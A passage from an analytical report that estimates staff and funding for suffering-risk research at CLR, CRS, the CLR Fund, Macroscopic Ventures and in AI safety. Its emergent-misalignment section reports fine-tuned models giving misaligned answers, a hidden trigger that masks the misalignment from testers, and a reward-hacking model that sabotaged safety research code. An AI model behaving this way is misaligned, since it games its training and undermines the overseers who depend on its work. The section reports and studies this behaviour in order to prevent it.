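CRS's appeal for $200,000 also works out at $67,000 for each full-time person it would support. The match is partly a coincidence, since CRS's figure also has to cover some other costs. But it suggests that a paid full-time employee costs roughly the same at both organisations, and that CRS is cheaper mainly because it has no expensive office and some of its people work for little or nothing. Computing is another reason, since CLR planned to spend slightly more on computing and online participants in 2025 than CRS planned to spend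 on everything in 2026.

Full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) seems a better measure than spending of how much s-risk work goes on. This kind of research depends mainly on people's time, and an unpaid co-founder who works on s-risks all week contributes to the field just as a salaried one does. Spending figures leave out that unpaid work but include the rent on a London office. They do capture some things that FTE leaves out, such as the computing that some experiments need. They are also more relevant to a donor who wants to know how quickly the organisations could absorb another $100,000.

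Whether we count spending or staff makes little difference to the 80,000 Hours score. At the rubric's $100,000 per full-time worker, CLR's $2 million would correspond to 20 staff and CRS's $200,000 to two. CLR has fewer than 20 and CRS has more than two. Together, their $2.2 million gives a neglectedness score of about 9.3 and their 14 FTE give about 9.7, a difference too small to justify changing one's mind about s-risks.

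### A recount of dedicated workers

We can use the staff lists to estimate how many people work on s-risks and compare the result with Hilton's upper bound. We do this in three ways because it isn't obvious who should count.

The narrow count includes only researchers, of whom CLR has six. At CRS, Vinding and Baumann clearly qualify, and David Veldran, who writes about suffering-focused ethics on CRS's blog, arguably does too. The middle count includes all staff at both organisations, on the view that researchers would get less done without people to run payroll, raise money and organise courses.

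The wide count adds CLR's four affiliates, its eight summer fellows and three of its outside advisers. Of these advisers, Brian Tomasik has written more than a hundred essays on reducing suffering. Oesterheld, a former CLR researcher, studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University and mentors CLR's fellows. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, still collaborates with CLR staff on some projects. The count leaves out CLR's other three advisers because two advise on operations and CLR doesn't describe the third, a co-founder, as currently doing research.

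| Who counts | CLR, November 2026 | CRS, late 2025 | Independents, November 2026 | Total people | Approximate FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: researchers | 6 | 2–3 | 0 | 8–9 | up to 9 |
| Middle: all staff | 9 | 7 | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| Wide: staff, affiliates, summer fellows and independents | 21 | 7 | 3 | 31 | 15–22 |

The FTE column is partly guesswork. It assumes that all of CLR's staff are full-time and that the 2026 fellowship lasted two months, as in 2023 and 2024, so the eight fellows add only 1.3 FTE to the year. The lower end of the wide range excludes affiliates and independents, and the upper end counts all seven as full-time, which is almost certainly too high, since one of the affiliates is a master's student and one of the advisers has a university post.

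The dates also differ by about a year. CRS planned its 2026 budget around a larger team, but its staff numbers could have changed if its appeal did badly or unusually well. If CRS had gone back to three people, the middle count would be 12.

All three totals are well below 50, but they rule out a field as small as five people, which Hilton's figure alone would have allowed. The definition still matters because, under logarithmic returns, one more person adds 3.7 times as much to a field of eight as to a field of 31. But the two organisations have about 14 FTE staff in total, so a much lower number for dedicated work would be hard to justify.

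One reason for a slightly lower estimate is that CRS does not work only on s-risks. It also publishes on suffering-focused ethics, and its stated mission covers severe suffering in the present as well as the future. Vinding's forthcoming book, for example, is partly about the personal challenges of trying to reduce suffering. If CRS spent half its time on s-risks, the middle count would fall from 14 FTE to 11.5.

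### Who is missing from the recount

The larger error is probably in the other direction. The recount covers two organisations and a few people whom CLR lists by name. It leaves out independent researchers who live on grants, including those whom CLR itself funds, and the staff of the foundations that support this work. It also leaves out academics, and employees of AI companies or AI safety organisations who chose their projects because of s-risks. CLR's 2025 review mentions getting advice from "others in the s-risk and acausal safety communities", so there are at least some such people. ("Acausal" refers to agents that influence each other's decisions without any direct contact.)

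Publications would not be a reliable way to find outside researchers working on s-risks. CLR leaves much of its own research unpublished because it thinks drawing more attention to s-risks could be harmful. Outside researchers who share this concern may also leave work unpublished, in which case search results would be weak evidence of how many there are.

CLR's events give a rough idea of how many people are interested. It held a retreat for 33 people in October 2022, and its introductory fellowships had 24 participants in 2023 and 23 in 2024. In 2022 it also spoke with more than 150 people who might contribute to its mission, and thought perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable members of the community. Most of these people were presumably students or had other jobs. Someone who reads about s-risks for six weeks should not count as a worker, but these numbers make it plausible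 that a dozen or more people outside CLR and CRS do some relevant research.

In 2022, when Hilton published his estimate, CLR had an average of 15 staff by headcount and nine summer fellows, making 24 people. CRS's salary bill of £98,277 suggests that it had only a few paid staff. Hilton's upper bound therefore allows for about 20 people elsewhere, which seems reasonable for a field whose members mostly knew one another. Nothing in the two organisations' records suggests that the bound was too low.

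It also seems to hold in 2026. The wide count is 31, so the total would stay below 50 even with 18 more people. Finding out whether there are that many would take a proper survey. Even if there are, they would probably add less to the work than their number suggests. If all 18 spent half their time on s-risks, the field would have 49 people but only about 24 to 31 FTE.

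## Grants from the CLR Fund and Macroscopic Ventures

Some people who work on s-risks live on grants, so they aren't on any staff list. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page lists 46 such grants, paid between September 2018 and March 2026. CLR pools donations for the fund, and a small group of managers gives the money to the people and projects they think will do most to reduce s-risks, but not to CLR itself.

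Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gives away far more than the CLR Fund. It funds work on conflict between AI systems, malevolent actors and the welfare of AI systems, but its job adverts describe these aims without mentioning s-risks. Annual funding for s-risk reduction is about $2 million if none of Macroscopic's money is counted and about $30 million if all of it is.

### The CLR Fund's 46 grants

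The fund paid 31 of its grants in dollars, 14 in pounds and one in euros. At $1.33 to the pound, they add up to about $1.65 million.

| Year of first payment | Grants | Total | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | $53,000 | $27,000 to free a philosophy student from teaching |
| 2019 | 6 | $223,000 | $82,000 to free a philosopher from teaching |
| 2020 | 5 | $354,000 | $145,000 for a master's degree in computer science |
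| 2021 | 7 | $531,000 | $251,000 to the University of Michigan |
| 2022 | 8 | $202,000 | $85,000 for a master's degree in computer science |
| 2023 | 5 | $101,000 | $39,000 for a degree in AI ethics |
| 2024 | 10 | $175,000 | $52,000 for a degree in philosophy of science |
| 2025 | 1 | $1,300 | $1,300 for research on AI misalignment |
| 2026, to late November | 2 | $6,600 | $5,000 for research on harmful scenarios |

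The fund paid a few grants in instalments over two or three years. Counting each instalment in the year it was paid would lower the 2020 total by about $68,000 and raise the 2022 total by about $56,000, but 2021 would still have the highest total.

The CLR Fund made more grants in 2024 than in any other year, but they were small, averaging $17,500 compared with $76,000 in 2021. It made only one grant in 2025, in October, ten months after its last grant of 2024. Its two grants in 2026 were for $5,000 and £1,200.

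The list doesn't explain the fall. The fund may have run short of money or good applicants, or its managers may have had less time for it. Some applicants may also have found money elsewhere, though BlueDot Impact's grants can't explain why the CLR Fund gave so little in 2025, because BlueDot made nearly all of them in 2026. BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the charitable funding platform Manifund.

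Research projects received 25 of the 46 grants and $786,000, or 48% of the money. Twelve grants for university study totaled $696,000, or 42%. The rest went to four teaching buy-outs ($135,000), which pay a university to release someone from teaching, and five grants for career support ($30,000).

These grants are hard to convert into working time because a large share goes to study. In 2020 the fund gave Anthony DiGiovanni, then a doctoral student in statistics, $36,081 for a semester's tuition and a stipend. He estimated that this would free about 15 hours a week for 15 weeks, a total of 225 hours, or roughly six weeks of full-time work. The 80,000 Hours rubric assumes that $100,000 pays for one full-time worker for a year, so the same grant would count as more than four months of work.

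That comparison slightly undervalues the grant, because the managers also hoped that DiGiovanni would make important contributions later. He later wrote CLR's introductory guide to s-risks. A scholarship can lead to much more s-risk work than the recipient does during the degree, or to none if the recipient loses interest. Neither result is visible in the year of payment.

### Which of these grants count

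All 46 grants count as dedicated work if classified by the funder's purpose, because the managers aim to reduce s-risks, but far fewer do if classified by the recipient's purpose.

The managers published a paragraph or more about each of the 20 grants that began between 2018 and 2021, worth $1.16 million in total. For four of them, they either doubted that the work had much to do with s-risks or did not expect the recipient to specialise in them:

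- Jaime Sevilla received $12,147 to model when decisions are urgent. The managers thought he was unlikely to make s-risks a main focus of his research, and didn't consider the project a priority for reducing them.
- Johannes Treutlein received $144,579 for his master's degree. He did not intend to focus mainly on s-risks in his career, although he planned to study a subject from CLR's research agenda.
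- Wild Animal Initiative received $39,200 for research on animal welfare and the long-term future. The managers did not think such research served the fund's main priorities. They approved the grant partly because they had a lot of money available.
- Kaj Sotala, who had co-written an early paper on s-risks and advanced AI, received $50,083 to study the mind as a collection of interacting agents. The managers considered some of this work only indirectly relevant to s-risks.

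These four grants total $246,000, or 21% of the money. At the other extreme, the managers described seven individual recipients as committed to CLR's mission, or as motivated to reduce suffering or to work on s-risks. Those seven received $298,000, or 26%.

The remaining nine grants, worth $618,000, are harder to classify. They include $81,503 for Arif Ahmed, a Cambridge philosopher, to write about decision theory, and $26,000 for surveys of people's ethical views and their attitudes to wild-animal suffering. Another reader might move a grant or two between the groups, but more than half of the money would probably still be in the middle group.

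The largest grant, which is also the hardest case, is the $251,060 that the fund gave the University of Michigan in October 2021 for a two-year project under Michael Wellman, a computer scientist. His group works on empirical game-theoretic analysis, in which researchers simulate agents playing various strategies and use the results to estimate how well each strategy does against the others. The project was to extend this method and apply it to the design of AI systems that bargain. The money would pay for a graduate student, some of Wellman's and a senior scientist's time, travel and computing.

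The managers hoped that publications from the project would draw other researchers to bargaining problems, and that people would use its tools to develop solutions. Their case for the grant did not mention s-risks, but the research is relevant to them because AI systems that bargain badly might carry out threats. The managers disagreed about the merits of the research but decided that the grant was worth the risk.

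Leaving out this grant would reduce the fund's 2021 total from $531,000 to $280,000. A relevance weight would instead count part of the grant. At a weight of 10%, for example, the grant would add $25,000 of effective funding, or about $12,500 for each year of the project. But nobody has measured such a weight, and the managers who knew the project best disagreed about its value.

The 26 grants made since 2022 are even harder to classify because the managers have published only a line about each. Some are clearly relevant, such as one for a study of what moral uncertainty implies for prioritising s-risks. But a "year-long research project on short AI timelines" might have been about s-risks or about AI in general.

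### Macroscopic's history and aims

Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded Macroscopic in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). It changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and has since become Macroscopic Ventures.

Its wealth has varied widely. The EA Forum wiki entry *Polaris Ventures* puts its assets at around $200 million in July 2022. Earlier versions of the entry gave about $45 million for late 2020, $350 million for May 2021 and $550 million for September 2021, with most of the 2021 wealth in assets that were hard to sell. These swings probably reflect changing asset prices much more than giving, since the two large grants that the entry records for 2021 came to $18 million: $15 million for the Cooperative AI Foundation and $3 million for a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Both recipients support research on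 how AI systems can cooperate.

The EA Forum's more recent wiki entry, *Macroscopic Ventures*, describes three aims. The first is to reduce existential risks from conflict, for example by funding cooperative AI. The second is to stop malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI to cause a catastrophe, possibly by controlling access to computing power or improving information security. The third is to improve the welfare of AI systems. Past grantees include CLR, the Institute for Law and AI, and a New York University programme on minds and ethics.

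All three aims could plausibly reduce s-risks. The founders may also have had s-risks in mind, since Althaus co-wrote the 2016 essay that called s-risk reduction a neglected priority. In a 2025 job advert, *Operations Manager*, Macroscopic Ventures asked applicants to share two values: suffering-focused ethics, which gives special priority to reducing suffering, and longtermism, which emphasises the effects of our actions on the far future. But those values do not make every grant dedicated s-risk work. A grant to improve information security at an AI company, for instance, might appeal just as much to someone who only wanted to prevent human extinction.

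### How much Macroscopic gives

The wiki entry puts Macroscopic's 2025 grants at around $30 million, but Macroscopic said in its own advert that it had allocated $30 million to "combined grantmaking and impact investing" for that year. Macroscopic may have spent on grants alone what it had planned for both, or a wiki editor may have mistaken the whole allocation for grants. Manifund reports the same figure but cites the wiki, so this is not independent confirmation. It is safest to treat $30 million as the top of the plausible range for grants.

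Investments need to be counted separately from grants because Macroscopic gets an asset in return and may make a profit. For example, it bought shares in two of Anthropic's early funding rounds. Anthropic uses most of its capital to build and sell AI models, so counting those purchases as spending on s-risks would greatly overstate that spending.

The 2026 figure, too, may include investments, and it is a maximum. According to Macroscopic's grants page, as quoted by Manifund, Macroscopic plans to give "up to $100m" to organisations and individuals in its focus areas. In a recruitment post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Macroscopic described a plan to deploy up to $100 million in grants and investments combined. Neither statement shows how much it paid out, so using $100 million as annual spending on s-risks could overstate even Macroscopic's total grants several times over.

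Macroscopic also funds animal welfare, which may reduce s-risks indirectly, and efforts to improve reasoning and democracy. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of 11 of Macroscopic's 17 staff work on AI safety. If the grants were divided in the same proportion, about $19 million of the $30 million would go to AI. This estimate is rough because one employee can handle a few huge grants or many small ones.

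Grant-by-grant records would be better. The available database, Manifund's *Trace*, draws on sources including Macroscopic's grants page and labels donations by cause. However, an AI system assigns most of those labels, and Manifund guesses the totals for funders that do not report their donations.

Even at $19 million, Macroscopic would have spent about nine times as much as CLR and CRS planned to spend in 2025. At $30 million, it would have been almost as large as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the main funders of work on extinction risk from AI. That fund recommended $34.33 million in its 2025 round, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

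### Counting the same money twice

Adding funders' grants to charities' spending can count the same money twice. Suppose Macroscopic gives CLR $500,000 and CLR spends it on researchers. Adding the grant to CLR's spending would give $1 million, although CLR spent only $500,000.

The EA Forum lists CLR among Macroscopic's past grantees but gives neither a date nor an amount, so the overlap in 2025 is unknown. It can't be more than the roughly $2 million CLR planned to spend that year. CRS relies on individual donors, so its budget shouldn't overlap with Macroscopic's grants.

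Longer chains of grants cause the same problem. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Cooperative AI Foundation*, the foundation started with the $15 million from Macroscopic and makes its own grants from that endowment. It then gave $500,000 to the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that Macroscopic had already promised $3 million. Adding up all three grants would give $18.5 million, although Macroscopic had committed only $18 million. Adding the laboratory's own spending would count up to $3.5 million again.

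The dates in a list of Macroscopic's grants would also be misleading, because the list would show $15 million in 2021, but the foundation's grant to the laboratory covers 2021 to 2025. To measure how much work happens each year, it is better to count money when researchers or their employers spend it. Donors who want to know how much others are giving can count it at the source instead, but mixing the two methods causes errors.

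The CLR Fund overlaps with CLR's accounts too, because CLR has paid many of the fund's grants itself. In 2024 these grants came to about £130,000, close to the difference of roughly £140,000 between CLR's total expenditure and its spending excluding restricted-fund grants. The £2.36 million on the charity register therefore already includes them, and adding them again would count them twice. CLR's 2025 budget excludes them, so it is a better starting point.

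The Effective Altruism Foundation, CLR's former parent, paid every CLR Fund grant made before CLR became independent in late 2021, and some later ones until late 2024. Adding the foundation's spending to the fund's list of grants would count those grants twice, and using only CLR's accounts would miss them.

### Three estimates of annual funding

The table gives estimates for 2025, using CLR's budget of about $2 million and CRS's of about $125,000. The ranges for Macroscopic allow for it funding anywhere from none to all of CLR's budget.

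| What counts | Funding in 2025 | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|
| CLR and CRS | $2.12 million | 9.3 |
| Those two plus the CLR Fund | $2.12 million | 9.3 |
| All of the above plus Macroscopic's AI grants, assuming $19 million | $20–22 million | 7.3–7.4 |
| All of the above plus all of Macroscopic's grants, assuming $30 million | $30–32 million | 7.0 |

Adding the CLR Fund makes no visible difference because it gave only $1,300 that year. Earlier scholarships may still have been paying for work in 2025, but using the fund's 2022 to 2025 average of about $120,000 a year raises the second estimate to $2.24 million, which still gives a score of 9.3.

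Macroscopic's grants matter far more, since including all of them multiplies the total by about 15 and lowers the score by more than two points. The last two rows probably overstate s-risk funding, because they count a dollar for AI governance the same as a dollar for CLR. With a relevance weight of 10%, $30 million in grants would add $3 million and bring the total to about $5.1 million, for a score of 8.6. At 7%, Macroscopic would contribute as much effective funding as CLR and CRS together.

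Macroscopic's giving can change the estimate even if most of it isn't about s-risks. Under logarithmic returns, giving it a weight of 10% would reduce the value of one more dedicated dollar by a factor of 2.4, assuming that the grants use up the same opportunities as dedicated funding. The estimate would still be too low if other funders of AI safety or digital-mind research also reduce s-risks, even if they have never heard the term.

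### The people behind the money

Several people have worked for more than one of these organisations. Vollmer helped approve the CLR Fund's grants from 2018 to 2021 and co-founded Macroscopic during that period. Lukas Gloor, who wrote the 2016 essay with Althaus, was an early manager of the fund.

Tobias Baumann works at CRS and has helped manage the CLR Fund since 2021. In 2020, he and Althaus wrote an article about the long-term dangers of malevolent actors, a topic that later became one of Macroscopic's priorities. Stefan Torges, another manager of the fund, sits on CLR's board. Emery Cooper, who has approved grants with them, now works at the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that Macroscopic helped establish, according to a copy of the fund's page on Granted AI, a grant-search site.

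Treutlein, Sotala and another grantee, Tobias Pulver, had all worked for CLR before the fund gave them a total of $260,000, or 22% of everything it awarded in grants that began between 2018 and 2021. Two of the three managers who approved the first grants to Treutlein and Pulver had worked with them. The managers acknowledged the conflict of interest and said they had considered it carefully. They also argued that grants within their existing network were especially cost-effective for them to make.

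That is plausible, since it takes less time to assess someone whose work you know. But it makes the list a poor sample of everyone who might work on s-risks, because a capable researcher whom nobody at CLR had met may never have applied. Three people received more than one grant, so the 46 grants went to at most 42 recipients. A list this short would be stronger evidence of a small field if the fund had searched widely.

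The overlap may also make agreement between the organisations weaker evidence. If CLR, CRS and Macroscopic all consider AI conflict an important source of s-risks, they may partly be repeating a view that a few colleagues worked out together. Their judgement could still be right, and they have thought about the subject longer than almost anyone else. But anyone estimating relevance weights should also ask researchers in neighbouring fields, who have less reason to share their assumptions.

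## How much AI safety work also reduces suffering risks

AI safety is the largest field whose work might also reduce s-risks. It has roughly 1,100 full-time workers, compared with about 14 at CLR and CRS. An average relevance weight of 1.3% would be enough for AI safety to double the effective resources going to s-risks.

### People in AI safety

The most detailed recent count of people working on AI safety is McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which estimates about 600 FTE in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 non-technical ones. To estimate the number of technical staff, he looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on safety.

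McAleese gives no error range, and readers found both overcounts and undercounts. He listed one organisation twice, with 10 FTE in one row and 40 in another. A commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 he had listed. He also acknowledged that many company staff might work on safety only some of the time, and his method leaves them out.

Another commenter noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that he might still be missing a third to a half of technical researchers. If so, there would be 900 to 1,200 of them. But part of the revision came from a change of method. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from one person, whereas in 2025 he assumed that each had been its current size since the year it was founded. That change raises the figures for past years without implying that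 the current one is too low.

An older estimate, from January 2023, did come with a range. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) put the number at about 400, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. Scaling that interval to an estimate of 1,100 would give 550 to 2,750.

80,000 Hours says in its career guide that "probably around 1,000" people do research on AI alignment and control. This figure isn't independent of McAleese's estimate, which the guide cites in a footnote. 80,000 Hours also counts all 1,100 people in that estimate as alignment and safety researchers, although nearly half of them do non-technical work. For technical research alone, 600 is the better figure.

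80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" focus on the most important challenges from AI, which is a wider category. The career guide also says readers could be among the first 10,000 people working on these risks, which is best read as a rough upper limit on the current number.

At McAleese's growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, his total would reach nearly 1,400 by autumn 2026. The actual number could well be higher, since funding has grown much faster than that.

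### Money in AI safety

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Manifund's November 2026 digest lists 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice, because Coefficient Giving funds other grantmakers on the list. They exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

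Even if the 2026 forecast is right, much of the money will pay for work in later years. For example, Coefficient Giving recently committed more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

Dividing $566 million by 1,100 people gives about $515,000 per worker, while CLR and CRS planned to spend about $150,000 per FTE. The comparison is crude because the grants don't pay the company staff McAleese counts. Still, a dollar of AI safety funding seems to buy much less working time than a dollar given to the two s-risk charities. A relevance weight of 5% per person would then equal about 1.5% per dollar. Applying 5% to the money as well would overstate the overlap more than threefold, so the estimates below are based on the number of people.

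Some AI safety funding is already dedicated to reducing s-risks. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), or 0.6% of the total.

### Emergent misalignment

How much weight AI safety deserves depends on what its researchers do. *Emergent misalignment* is a useful test case because CLR and the large AI companies have both worked on it.

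AI developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. In February 2025, Jan Betley and seven co-authors published an experiment in which they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

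The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the rate depends a good deal on which questions are asked.

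Two control experiments help to explain the result. A model fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did a model fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Insecure code was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the assistant in the examples quietly harming someone who trusted it.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have missed the problem.

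One explanation involves *personas*, which CLR describes as bundles of correlated traits. A model learns from text by many kinds of people, including malicious ones. If fine-tuning rewards it for one malicious act, the easiest adjustment may be to behave more like a malicious character in general.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) collaborated on the original paper. Co-author Niels Warncke is a researcher there, and two other co-authors, Daniel Tan and Martín Soto, have been CLR summer fellows. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) also lists two later studies. One found that examples of reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task properly, can cause emergent misalignment. The other produced emergent misalignment with training data that contained no misaligned behaviour.

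In a June 2025 follow-up, OpenAI researchers examined the affected models with a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct features. They found that one feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, had a particularly strong influence on whether the model gave misaligned answers. They could also reverse most of the misalignment by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

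In November 2025, Anthropic researchers showed that the problem could arise in more realistic training. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

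### Inoculation prompting

CLR also led work on a remedy called *inoculation prompting*. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "write insecure code", and removes it before anyone uses the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training should change the model's general character less. The request for insecure code in the security class may have protected the model in much the same way.

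In a simple experiment that illustrates the method, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on replies that were both in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction to speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model still used capital letters but mostly went back to English.

Anthropic researchers tried a similar approach with reward hacking, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated on almost every task, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

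A separate group that included Anthropic researchers developed inoculation prompting at about the same time as CLR, so the idea would probably have appeared without CLR, perhaps within weeks. CLR may still have helped it spread or clarified when it applies. But a donor who funded this research because almost nobody works on s-risks would have got less for the money than they would expect from the headcount of 14.

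### Whether the companies' research should count

CLR studies malicious personas because it considers them an especially worrying failure from an s-risk perspective. An AI system indifferent to humans might kill everyone to obtain resources, but a spiteful or sadistic one might want its victims to suffer, which would be an agential s-risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic study the same thing for more ordinary reasons, since no company wants to sell a model that sabotages its customers' code. If a company researcher and a CLR researcher run almost the same experiment, the results are equally useful whatever their motives, so the company researcher's relevance weight should be close to 100%. The 80,000 Hours rule instead counts CLR's four empirical researchers in full and leaves the companies' research out of the s-risk count.

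That applies to only a small part of the companies' safety work. It also assumes that emergent misalignment is closely related to s-risks, which is uncertain. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers most of the time, and saying that AI should enslave humans is different from having a lasting desire to cause pain. Methods that prevent this kind of misbehaviour might not prevent a more specific trait such as spite.

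CLR has begun to study spite directly. In research it has not yet published, it investigated whether training models on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, makes them spiteful. In such a game, a player who wants to do well and a player who wants the opponent to do badly choose the same moves. Training therefore rewards both motives equally, and a model could learn either. The difference would appear only in other games, where a spiteful player would give up some of its own winnings to hurt the opponent.

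Few people outside CLR seem likely to prioritize this question, although the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, helped fund the work. Persona research as a whole is therefore much less neglected than the part most directly related to s-risks.

### Cooperative AI and safe Pareto improvements

Research on how AI systems deal with one another varies in the same way. As 80,000 Hours explains, researchers in the broad field of *cooperative AI* look for ways to ensure that AI systems that seem safe individually don't produce bad outcomes when they interact with each other or with people. Most of those outcomes would be far less serious than an s-risk. For example, two purchasing agents that fail to agree on a price waste an opportunity, but they don't threaten to create vast suffering.

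*Safe Pareto improvements* are a much narrower topic. They are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies the agents would otherwise have used. Suppose two AI systems have a 10% chance of failing to agree, which would lead to a war in which each loses 100 units of value. Each then has an expected loss of 10. Before negotiating, both commit to make the same demands they would have made anyway, but to settle any failure by a contest in which each loses only 5. The expected loss falls to 0.5 without either side conceding anything.

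These arrangements are safe only if the demands stay the same. If one side became more aggressive because failure would now do less harm, the other could end up worse off than before. CLR is studying why AI systems might not adopt these arrangements by default, and when attempts to promote them could backfire. It is also drafting policies that AI companies could adopt to keep these arrangements possible.

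Very few people work on this. At CLR, DiGiovanni leads the research on a two-person conceptual team, and one of the four research affiliates studies conflict between AI systems. Outside CLR, Oesterheld, who introduced the idea with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, also works on it. Counting a few others who work on it part-time, two to five FTE seems a fair guess. Most of these people have s-risks in mind.

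Cooperative AI is larger, though nobody appears to have counted the people working on it. A recent call for proposals gives some idea of the scale. Google DeepMind, Google.org, Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation offered up to $10 million for multi-agent safety, in awards lasting one to two years, according to Manifund. The full amount would support 50 to 100 people at $100,000 per worker per year, but only 10 to 20 at the $515,000 that AI safety as a whole seems to receive. The funders had announced no awards by November 2026, so most of these people may not have started.

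If we also count researchers who already have funding, perhaps 20 to 100 FTE work on cooperative AI, and 50 is a convenient middle figure. Most of them probably don't have s-risks in mind. Of the five funders, only the Cooperative AI Foundation has close ties to the s-risk community, through the endowment it received from Macroscopic.

A new researcher would therefore find a few colleagues working on safe Pareto improvements and perhaps ten times as many in the rest of cooperative AI.

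### Where CLR's summer fellows went

A staff count also misses people who trained at an s-risk organisation and then left. CLR names 65 summer fellows from 2020 to 2026, and the 57 who took part before 2026 have had time to move on.

| Fellows of 2020–2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| On CLR's staff | 3 |
| CLR research affiliates | 2 |
| On CLR's board | 1 |
| No current role at CLR | 51 |

Only 5% of the 57 former fellows are on CLR's staff. CLR hired Tan after his fellowship in 2025, for example, but no longer lists him.

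At least three of the 51 went on to closely related work. One joined the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that Macroscopic helped to establish, another became research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Soto co-wrote the paper on emergent misalignment. Many of the others probably work in AI safety too. MATS, a larger training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that 80% of its earlier participants went on to work in the field. At that rate, about 40 of CLR's 51 would have done the same, though MATS is more prestigious and may have a higher rate than most programmes.

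People who stay in AI safety do not necessarily work on s-risks. If ten of the 51 spent half their time on s-risks, they would add five FTE to the 14 at CLR and CRS, an increase of more than a third. If all ten worked at AI safety organisations, McAleese's total of 1,100 would probably already include most of them. It would then be more accurate to count each of the ten as half an FTE and remove them from the 1,100 than to count them twice.

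The fellows may also influence their colleagues. Someone who spent a summer thinking about threats between AI systems might later notice a dangerous design that others would have missed. Nobody has measured this effect, and it could easily be close to zero for a fellow who now works on computer security, for example.

### The case for a high weight

Most s-risk researchers expect advanced AI to be involved in the worst outcomes, either as the cause or as a tool. If developers can't control their systems' goals, they can't ensure that those systems avoid cruelty, refuse to carry out threats or leave suffering minds out of their simulations. General progress on alignment and control would help with all three.

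80,000 Hours points out that even after wiping out humanity, an AI system might continue to develop technology, and animals or digital minds might suffer as a result. Preventing an AI takeover could therefore reduce s-risks as well as the risk of extinction.

CLR's staffing and plans are also some evidence of overlap. It has put four of its six researchers on experiments with AI models, and it plans to collaborate more with the rest of the AI safety community. It presumably wouldn't do so if the field's methods and results were mostly irrelevant to its aims.

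### The case for a low weight

80,000 Hours is more cautious, saying that only some of the AI work it recommends seems directly relevant to s-risks. Its examples include research on how AI systems interact, and work to ensure that mistakes in design or operation don't have extremely bad results. Much AI safety work has other aims, such as stopping terrorists from using a model to build biological weapons.

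General alignment work also leaves some causes of s-risks unaddressed. A perfectly obedient AI system would do whatever a sadistic dictator asked. Two such systems, each obeying its own government, could still threaten each other and carry out the threats.

AI safety work that only partly succeeds might even increase suffering risks. Brian Tomasik, one of CLR's advisers, has argued that an AI system with almost the right goals could cause more suffering than one with completely alien goals. The nearly aligned system might create a great many conscious beings and get some detail of their welfare badly wrong, whereas the alien one might have no use for such beings. CLR warns in its review that many intuitive ways of reducing s-risks can have unintended consequences, and it has developed tools for checking whether its own interventions might backfire.

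When work accidentally makes an s-risk more likely, it makes more sense to give that work a weight of zero in the formula for effective resources and adjust the estimate of scale than to give it a negative weight. Such work increases the scale of the problem, but it doesn't create more room for dedicated researchers the way removing 50 of their colleagues would.

### A weight built from parts

A single weight for all of AI safety hides most of this disagreement. Dividing the 1,100 people into three groups makes the assumptions easier to challenge. The figure of 50 people working on cooperative AI comes from the estimate above. The figure of 100 people studying how harmful traits arise in models is a guess, as are all the weights.

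| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people on cooperation between AI systems | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 100 people on how harmful traits arise | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 950 people on everything else | 0% | 1% | 5% |
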